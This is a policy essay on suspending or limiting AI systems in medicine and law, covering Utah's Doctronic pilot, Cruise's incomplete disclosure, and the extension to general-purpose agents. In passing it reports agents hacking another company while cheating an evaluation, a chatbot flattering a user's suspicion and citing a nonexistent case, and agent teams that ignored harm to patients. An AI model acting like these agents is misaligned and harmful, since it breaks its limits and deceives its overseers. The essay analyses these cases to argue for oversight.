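| A breach of scope | A pharmacy's computer for an excluded drug; an auditor for an excluded patient | At once for drugs; after an audit for patients |
| A late or false report | The regulator | The day after a missed deadline; for a false report, only once someone discovers it |
| Expiry of the grant | Nobody has to act | On the date |

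Doctronic would face penalties under its agreement for renewing a prescription for a controlled substance, even if nobody had suspended the pilot. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) also lets the state remove a company immediately for breaking its agreement.

Utah gave an earlier company more time. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the maker of a wellness app for teenage students had 30 days to fix the problem if the app inadvertently strayed into conversations that require a therapist's licence. A grace period is reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes strays, but it would be dangerous for prescribing software, which could renew an excluded drug for thousands of patients in 30 days.

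### A serious injury

Utah has a strict rule on serious incidents for only two of its pilots, run by Nolla Health and Expect Fitness, in which software assesses a patient and starts treatment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these companies must report any severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours. The report triggers an immediate pause in autonomous decisions, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

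Doctronic's agreement, signed in October 2025, has no such deadline. It requires the company to report complaints and any harm it learns a renewal has caused, and to send the state a monthly report. Doctronic could arguably wait several weeks to report a patient's serious bleed. The office treats new prescriptions as riskier than renewals, which is usually right, but here the rule is stricter for acne creams and pelvic-floor exercises than for blood thinners.

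One injury is weak evidence of how often the software makes mistakes, since some patients on blood thinners bleed even under excellent care. The pause should give investigators time to find out whether the software was at fault. They can feed it the same patient's answers 100 times, then change one fact at a time, which nobody could do with a physician. If it keeps approving a renewal that a panel of physicians considers unsafe, every patient with the same facts is at risk, and the regulator should continue the suspension until the company fixes the fault.

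A regulator that waits for injuries also misses earlier warnings. The draft model bill submitted to ALEC includes material near misses in its definition of a "reportable event", such as a pharmacist stopping a dangerous renewal before the patient collects it. Near misses should be more common than injuries, so a regulator that hears about them has a better chance of finding a fault before it hurts anyone.

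### An error rate above a set level

Suppose a statute tolerates one serious error per 1,000 renewals and physicians check all of the next 5,000. Software that just meets the standard will make five serious errors on average, but will sometimes make more by chance. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly *k* errors when the average is *λ* is approximately e^(−*λ*)*λ*ᵏ/*k*!. Adding up these probabilities for every *k* above a given limit shows how often that limit would suspend the software.

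| True rate of serious errors | Average number in 5,000 | Chance of suspension at 11 or more | Chance of suspension at 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 (tolerated) | 5 | 1.4% | 13% |
| 2 per 1,000 | 10 | 42% | 78% |
| 3 per 1,000 | 15 | 88% | 98% |

A limit of 11 errors rarely suspends acceptable software, but it misses a doubled error rate more often than it catches one. A limit of eight catches most doubled rates but suspends acceptable software about one time in eight. With a larger sample of 20,000 checked renewals and a limit of 31 errors, the chance of suspending acceptable software would still be about 1.4%, but the chance of catching a doubled rate would rise to about 94%.

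Repeating the test also raises the chance of both wrongful and warranted suspensions. If a service handled 5,000 renewals a month and the state applied the limit of 11 every month, acceptable software would have about a 15% chance of at least one wrongful suspension in a year. Software with twice the tolerated rate of serious errors would have about an 80% chance of suspension within three months, but by then it would have made about 15 more serious errors than the law tolerates.

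These calculations assume that physicians check every renewal, but in the last phase of Doctronic's pilot they would check only 5% to 10%. If they checked 5% of 5,000 renewals, they would review 250, which would contain an average of 0.25 serious errors at the tolerated rate. Even if the rate tripled, there would be a 47% chance that they found none. They would find an average of 11 only if the true rate were 44 per 1,000.

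Suspending the software after a single error in the sample would not solve this. Acceptable software would fail 22% of the time, while software with a tripled error rate would pass 47% of the time. Pooling the monthly samples would eventually provide enough data, but checking 5,000 renewals would take 20 months. By then the software would have issued 100,000 renewals, and at the tripled rate about 300 of them would contain serious errors.

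A regulator could find problems sooner by having physicians review every renewal for a blood thinner and every renewal followed by a hospital stay within 30 days, alongside the random sample. These targeted cases would not give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but they would include more of the serious errors. Because one software fault can cause the same error many times, the statute could also require a suspension after, say, three serious errors with the same cause, even if the total stayed below the limit.

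The reviewers also need a definition of an error. According to State of Utah slides on early data from Doctronic, clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a trigger based on disagreements alone might suspend the software for ordinary differences of opinion. Independent physicians should first decide which disputed renewals were unsafe.

Utah does set numerical limits in another pilot, in which Legion Health's software renews psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the software's decisions to have a physician agreement rate above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000. Under the office's general policy, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. The office's summary of the Legion agreement gives no numerical threshold for returning the software to full review once monthly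 sampling has begun, which is when a threshold would be most useful.

### Errors that appear without an update

Software can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. This is known as performance drift, and it happens when the patients, equipment or medical practice come to differ from those in the software's training data. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off a sepsis-warning model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and made the alerts unreliable. The researchers who reset the British mammography software's threshold were correcting a similar problem.

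Renewal software could become outdated when treatment guidelines change or researchers discover a drug interaction. Its decisions would look the same as before, so the company might not notice the problem unless someone compared them with current practice. A statute could require the company to rerun a set of test cases every month, with physicians updating the correct answers as medicine changes. The test cases would not reveal changes in the patients using the software, so the company would also have to track their ages, illnesses and other drugs.

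Few device makers have committed to this kind of monitoring. In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices and found that only 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale. Some other manufacturers may monitor their devices without publishing a plan, but patients and outside researchers cannot check.

Recalls are the FDA's main way of dealing with faulty devices. Manufacturers usually start recalls voluntarily, and a software recall often means sending out a correction. The FDA can order a recall when a device would probably cause serious harm or death. Lee and colleagues (JAMA Health Forum, 2025) counted 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which supports close monitoring in that year. The other 890 devices may also have faults, because a recall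 happens only after someone notices one.

### Changes to the software

Cancelling a system's authority after every update would give companies a reason to leave known faults in place, but letting it survive any update would allow a company to pass a trial with one program and sell another. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, which Congress explicitly authorized in 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, assesses their risks, and specifies how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. Once the FDA has approved the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

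A plan for renewal software might allow the company to add newly discovered drug interactions or reword a confusing question. Before release, each new version would have to make no more unsafe approvals than the old one across 1,000 test cases. The plan would not cover adding injectable drugs, which Doctronic hopes to do. It would cover adjusting the system to approve more requests only if the company had specified in advance how it would show that the extra approvals were safe.

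Doctronic's agreement has no such plan. A state could write its own version for software the FDA has not reviewed. The regulator should keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly, or the company could train its software to pass them. The plan should also cover suppliers' changes, because a company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes.

The software could attach its version number to every order so that pharmacies' computers could reject orders from an unapproved version. Companies should also keep the last approved version ready to run. If an update goes wrong, they could restore that version within minutes, and patients might not notice any interruption.

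### Cruise and incomplete disclosure

Most of these triggers depend on information the company controls. California's experience with Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows what can happen when a regulator does not receive all of it.

The suspension order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023) describes an accident in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

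Cruise met state officials the next day and showed them video that ended at the first stop. According to the order, the company did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver.

The suspension took effect immediately. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that Cruise learned of it at 10:30 that morning and said it would stop all its driverless operations in San Francisco. The company had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not have lifted the suspension in the meantime.

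The incomplete video explains only part of the delay. The DMV received the full recording ten days after the meeting, then took another 11 days to act. A statute could shorten both periods by requiring the company to hand over the complete record of any serious injury within 24 hours and automatically suspending its authority if it does not.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresenting safety information as a ground for suspension, separate from its finding that the cars were unsafe. This is sensible, because a regulator cannot tell whether a product is safe if it cannot trust the company's reports. The car in the accident was operating under Cruise's deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned in its order that the company's driverless test cars, which had a separate permit, might respond to a pedestrian just as badly.

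Automatic suspension for injuries could tempt companies to hide them. The penalty for concealment therefore has to be worse than the penalty for the injury. For example, a reported injury could lead to a suspension of the AI system's authority, while an injury that the company knew about and hid would end that authority.

Penalties for concealment only work if somebody can discover it. Doctronic's monthly reports must include excerpts from a random sample of cases, but the company selects the sample. Utah has since added outside validation of the reported data. In 2026 the legislature also required regular audits of every company in the programme, but did not specify how often. The older text of the law in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* does not include this requirement. Auditors could look for unreported injuries by comparing a company's patient list with hospital and pharmacy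 records.

### Fixed triggers or official discretion

Utah can end its agreement with an AI company "at any time and for any reason". This gives the state more power over the company than a medical board has over a physician. A physician's licence is legally a form of property, so a board must normally hold a hearing before revoking it, although it can usually suspend the physician first if patients are in immediate danger. Under Utah's law, a company in the programme has no such property right.

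Discretion is useful because nobody can list every way new software might fail. Officials can act on a worrying pattern without proving that it breaks a rule, and they can ignore a misleading number, such as a rise in errors caused by one careless reviewer. But discretion protects patients only if officials are willing to use it. The office that can end Doctronic's pilot also negotiated it, and might find it hard to admit that the pilot had failed.

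When the medical board asked for a suspension of the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce refused and pointed to its authority to modify or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". The benchmarks had no numerical pass marks, so neither the board nor the public could tell what result would count as a failure. The refusal may well have been right, since physicians were still approving every renewal. But a published limit would have let both sides check the data against it instead of arguing about whom to trust.

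The agreement also has a slower procedure for a company that fails to meet its obligations. The office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to resolve the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the company cannot produce an adequate plan. The agreement sets no deadline for the plan. Officials could end the agreement while they wait, but they are not required to.

A statute could combine the two approaches by using fixed triggers as a minimum. Officials could suspend software before a trigger was met, but they could not keep it running after one was met unless someone outside the office that negotiated the agreement approved the reasons for doing so and published them. Fixed triggers would also let companies know in advance which results would make them lose their authority.

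Permanent licences will make the power to suspend more important. The ALEC draft would let a state official fine a company or restrict, suspend or revoke its licence, but the company could contest the decision and take it to court. Companies deserve that protection if they have invested heavily in a product, but a case could take months. The law should follow California's example and let a suspension stand while the company challenges it.

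An expiry date is the only trigger that works when nobody has noticed a problem. Utah's agreements last up to 12 months, and the current law allows up to two one-year extensions. The office told the public that Doctronic's pilot would not continue beyond October 2026 without a decision to renew it. To protect patients, the state should grant each extension only if the company's results justify it, and should publish those results. The statute leaves the criteria for extensions to the office's rules.

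### Keeping patients supplied during a suspension

Ending a service can also cause harm. The Cicero Institute argues that shortages of health professionals and long waits are "present harms, not hypothetical ones". The institute uses this argument to support licensing AI, but the argument applies equally to switching AI off. Some of Legion's patients take antidepressants, which can cause withdrawal symptoms if stopped suddenly.

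Suppose a service gives 20,000 patients 90 days of tablets at a time. If their renewal dates are evenly spread, about 220 will run out every day after a suspension. Reviewing their requests at 4.5 minutes each would take physicians almost 17 hours a day. Few clinics could take on that work without warning, so a company should have to keep enough physicians on call before its software may act alone. Emergency refills from pharmacists could cover some patients for up to a month.

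Regulators can often withdraw the software's autonomy without closing the service. California let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, and Utah's 24-hour rule returns decisions to physicians while patients continue to use the software. Returning decisions to physicians is much safer than a complete shutdown if they have time for meaningful review. It would not be enough if a data breach were still exposing patients' records or if the company had falsified the information the physicians relied on.

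A suspension can also cover only some drugs. Utah has removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines, from Doctronic's formulary. It has amended the agreement so that each group of medicines leaves the first phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The state could also return groups to that phase one at a time, restoring full physician review for blood thinners while the software continued to renew cholesterol tablets. If the fault lay in how the software questioned patients, however, every group would have to go back.

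## Whether medical precedents fit general-purpose AI agents

Utah can return one group of drugs to physician review because Doctronic's software does only one job. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser and an email account. It plans its own steps towards whatever goal the user sets, so it is not limited to one job. According to OpenAI, its GPT-6 Astra model can fill out online forms, update customer records, research a question and draft an email summary, analyse scientific data, and install and test software.

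A tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit could ask a general-purpose AI agent to get the money back. It might read her lease, look up the law, negotiate with the landlord by email and, if that failed, fill out a court claim.

The medical precedents rely on four conditions that are much easier to meet for a retinal camera than for a general-purpose agent: the law can list the permitted acts in advance, experts can check the answer, the product stays the same after its trial, and an investigator can trace each decision. Law is a useful comparison because many people already use AI for legal work without any regulator's permission. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers.

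### Who may practise law

States forbid the unauthorised practice of law much as they forbid unlicensed medicine. A committee draft of August 2026, in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), sets out Utah's rule. Practising law means representing another person's interests by applying the law to their particular facts when advising them, advocating for them or drafting their documents. With listed exceptions, only active members of the state bar may do this. Anyone else who does so risks civil penalties and a misdemeanour charge.

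Anyone may give general legal information, such as how rental deposits work, but an unlicensed person who told a tenant what her own lease entitled her to would probably be practising law. The rule on practising law also counts companies as "persons", so an AI company would find it harder to avoid than Utah's medical law, which refers to acts by an individual.

Few courts have applied such rules to AI. As of October 2026, the insurer Nippon Life was suing OpenAI in Illinois over the conduct of Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim. According to the allegations, as Kalish recounts them, her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case, and she asked ChatGPT whether he had "gaslit" her. It answered that he had. She then allegedly dismissed her lawyers and filed more than 60 court documents written by ChatGPT, one of which cited a nonexistent case.

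OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tool. Illinois has a 1917 statute against corporations providing legal services, but Nippon sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The court could therefore decide the case by ruling on whether that law covers software, without considering how accurate legal software should be.

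The dispute also involves harm to third parties, which the medical precedents hardly address. A bad prescription mainly hurts the patient who asked for it, whereas a baseless lawsuit also burdens the opponent and the court. A warning to the user would not protect Nippon, which never agreed to use ChatGPT.

### What Utah's legal sandbox measured

In August 2020, the Utah Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services, separate from the state's AI sandbox. Companies could apply to offer services through nonlawyers or to have nonlawyer owners. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, counted 76,216 services by January 2024. Consumers had made nine complaints, or one for every 8,468 services, about harms such as a wrong legal result or an unnecessary purchase.

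The figure provides almost no evidence about AI acting alone, because lawyers delivered about four-fifths of the services and had some involvement in the rest. The court authorised only one company to work with little or no involvement by lawyers, and that company withdrew without launching. Three audits of other companies found no substantial harm to consumers.

Complaints miss many legal mistakes, as they do medical ones. For example, someone who buys a defective will may die before anybody notices the defect. If only one harmed client in 100 complained, nine complaints would mean 900 harmed clients, or about 1.2% of services. The evaluation found no equivalent data on ordinary lawyers, so nobody can tell whether the sandbox did better or worse than they did. The total number of complaints is also uncertain, because the evaluation reports 14 but gives a rate that implies 19.

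Cornett and Bednarz work for IAALS, a research institute whose 2019 proposal was the main model for the sandbox. They had some stake in its success, but they were open about the weak data. The Utah committee's draft adds that the sandbox had two full-time employees, a volunteer board that met monthly, and no technology experts to vet applicants. It recommends that other states design their data collection before they start.

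Arizona abolished Rule 5.4, which barred nonlawyers from owning law firms, and now requires firms under the new system to have a compliance attorney. It also licenses paraprofessionals, who may give legal advice, negotiate and appear in court in fields such as family and criminal law. These reforms open legal work to new investors and workers, but they don't set an accuracy test that software could pass. According to the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026), the committee knew of no published figures showing that Arizona's reforms had improved access to legal help.

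### Notices in place of tests

Several states are deciding how to treat legal AI that never went through a sandbox. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* argues that differing state rules obstruct tools that could help people with everyday legal problems. The Utah committee's draft would remove the obstacle for any company that warns users that its tool is not a lawyer, that their conversations have no attorney–client privilege, and that the tool can make mistakes. The Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the committee's impression that the court was open to this approach.

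| Measure | What AI may do | Condition | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah draft rule | Provide legal services of any kind | Three warnings to the user | Committee draft |
| Texas statute | Anything covered by the law's exception for software and similar products | A clear statement that the product is no substitute for a lawyer | In force |
| Colorado policy | Provide legal services, except in matters of detention, safety or custody | Lawyer supervision or quality checks, disclosures, and no evidence of harm or deception | Three-year pilot |
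| New York Senate Bill S7263 | Nothing that licensing law forbids to an unlicensed person | None, since a warning is no defence | In committee |

Colorado adopted its policy in September 2025, and IAALS calls it the first of its kind. The state's lawyer regulator promises not to prosecute companies that meet its conditions. The policy is the only one of the four with both a scope limit and some check on quality, though it doesn't set an error rate. The Utah committee has left open whether to require a lawyer's involvement too.

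Texas's exception covers the sale and display of products such as books, forms and software. A program that helps a tenant fill in a form seems to fit. An agent that negotiates with her landlord does much more than display a form, so a court might not extend the exception to it.

New York is considering nearly the opposite approach. The summary of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) refers to chatbots "impersonating" licensed professionals, but the law firm Dechert describes a wider ban, covering substantive advice and "any action" that licensing laws already forbid unlicensed people to give or take. Injured users could sue the chatbot's owner or operator. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and professional practice begins.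 The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

A developer told the Utah committee that proposed New York legislation could shut down two of his organisation's tools for tenants, including one that helps them recover deposits. Neither the New York proposal nor the Utah draft would distinguish a deposit tool that is right 99% of the time from one that is right half the time.

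Federal consumer law comes closer to requiring evidence. According to the FTC, DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its documents and advice matched a human lawyer's. The final order, approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC case summary describes a broader restriction that covers unsupported claims to replace any professional service. But the order restricts DoNotPay's claims, so a company that made no such claims could offer equally bad legal help.

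States sometimes tolerate automated professional work without a formal test, as they do with tax software. The software applies the law to a user's facts and produces a document. The Utah committee says this would count as unauthorised practice in some places, yet nobody proposes to shut the software down. Utah's rule expressly allows tax preparers to complete returns. The medical precedents also fit tax returns better than lawsuits, because a return has a fixed set of questions and an expert can check most of the figures.

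### Why a list of acts may not contain an agent

A computer can enforce a formulary by checking each order separately, but a series of individually harmless actions by an agent can still cause harm. If a tenant lets an agent read messages from her lawyer and send emails to her landlord, it could send the landlord the lawyer's view of the weak points in her case using only permitted actions. With 20 permitted actions and ten steps, there are more than 10 trillion possible sequences, and a trial could test only a tiny fraction of them.

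Users can also give a general-purpose product tasks that its developer never listed. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

Written instructions may not be enough to keep an agent within the list. Kalish describes how a group of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company while trying to cheat an evaluation. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. A legal limit on an agent should therefore depend on controls outside the agent, such as a separate program that blocks unauthorised court filings.

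### Which answers experts can check

Some legal answers are as easy to check as a drug dose. A clerk can find out whether a cited case exists, and a lawyer can calculate a filing deadline. It is much harder to decide whether a tenant should accept 70% of her deposit today or go to court for all of it. The answer depends on how badly she needs the money and how a judge might see the evidence. She could also win despite bad advice or lose despite good advice, so the result of the case would not show whether the advice was good.

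A panel of lawyers could still grade the agent's work, much as physicians could grade renewals, but it would have to grade whole cases. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 95%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their own mistakes, so they may do better than this, but only a trial of complete tasks would show how much better.

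Tests of agents' general ability don't fill this gap. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents use a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Agents are improving quickly at skills they need to complete a court form, but a regulator can't use these scores to judge whether an agent should have filed the claim.

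### What counts as the same product

When a regulator authorises a diagnostic device, it can specify the software version and camera. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, the websites it reads and the other agents it works with, so that behaviour can change even when the model stays the same.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how much the arrangement of agents matters. They asked Anthropic's models to build a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs a single agent built the whole program, and in others one agent managed eight more, each of which wrote part of it. They ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

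The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, so treating only 27 sepsis patients, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget.

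Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents, the most capable model in the study, had a sensitivity 59 percentage points lower than programs built by one Mythos Preview agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. A regulator that had authorised Mythos Preview after testing one agent would have learned very little about how a team of nine would perform.

The results were quite different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Agents also wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 but smaller with most other models.

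The study was not a licensing test, since its agents built software from synthetic patient records and treated no patients, and the researchers compared teams with single agents, not with clinicians. The low sensitivity was partly due to the choice to save money. All the models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers. Still, the study gives a good reason to authorise a complete system, including the number of agents and their roles, rather than a model alone.

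### Whether anyone can trace the decision

Agents may do better here than people. A computer can record every search, message and file change, whereas a lawyer may not remember why they advised a client to settle. Srinivasan and colleagues used such records to find out what went wrong in the sepsis task. They had another AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

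Teams tested, noticed problems and fixed them less often than single agents. Members who noticed a problem outside their own part of the work were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Social scientists call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the safety gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

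When several agents share a task, a complete record may show that each did its part but none decided to accept the danger or took responsibility for the result. An injured patient's lawyer could trace every step and still not find the decision that caused the injury. The law can settle who pays compensation by making one company liable for the whole system, but the company would also need to assign a person or an agent to check the result.

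Having agents check each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Making one agent the safety lead, with power to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable arrangement also had the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this arrangement raised sensitivity by about 32 points compared with an ordinary team.

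### Permission for each act or for the whole agent

A legislature could let an agent plan freely but act only in approved ways. Nolla Health's acne software, with its preapproved treatments, already works similarly. The tenant's agent might have permission to send a standard demand letter, complete a small-claims form and accept any offer above an amount she had set. A separate program would block any other action until a lawyer approved it.

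The best argument for this design is that a regulator can test each act and withdraw permission for one without ending the others. Lawyers could grade 1,000 demand letters against an agreed standard, which would be impossible for "legal work" in general. The limits would also hold if an update made the agent worse or a misleading web page caused it to make errors. If Nippon's account of its dispute is accurate, a block on reopening settled cases without a lawyer could have stopped the first filing and most of what followed.

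But in law, advice is often the act itself. A program can easily block a court filing, but it may not be able to tell whether a sentence in a conversation is general information or advice about the tenant's own case. The Utah committee declined to sort legal technology by activity because the activities vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. England and Wales use a simpler division, which reserves certain activities for licensed lawyers and leaves the rest, including most legal advice, open to anyone. An American legislature could copy this by requiring permission only for a short list of acts with serious consequences. People would then have to rely on consumer law and lawsuits for protection against bad advice, which can be dangerous by itself if the allegations in the epilepsy case are true.

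The alternative is to license the whole agent for a field of work, as Bressman et al. propose for clinical AI. The best argument for this is that people's problems don't divide neatly into separate acts. The tenant seeking her deposit, for example, may also have a landlord who is evicting her. An agent permitted only to recover deposits could get her money back while she missed the deadline to contest the eviction. A competent lawyer would notice the larger problem and deal with it.

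The sepsis experiment partly supports this argument. Agents with narrow assignments tended to overlook dangers outside those assignments, and results improved when one agent had authority over the whole program. A long list of separate permissions could lead agents to overlook dangers in the same way in legal or medical work.

A broad licence, however, assumes that good performance on tested work predicts good performance on untested work. States accept that assumption for lawyers and physicians, but Mythos Preview had the largest safety gap on one task and the smallest on another. Success in deposit disputes would therefore be weak evidence that an agent could handle child custody cases. A regulator would need separate trials in each field, and would probably end up listing the fields the agent had passed in.

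For now, permission for each act is the safer choice, provided that one agent or person is responsible for the whole case. That agent or person should be able to stop the work and refer the tenant to a lawyer, even over a problem that is not on the list. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their safety lead more power by letting it rewrite the other agents' work, so a legislature would still need to test whether the power to stop and refer is enough.
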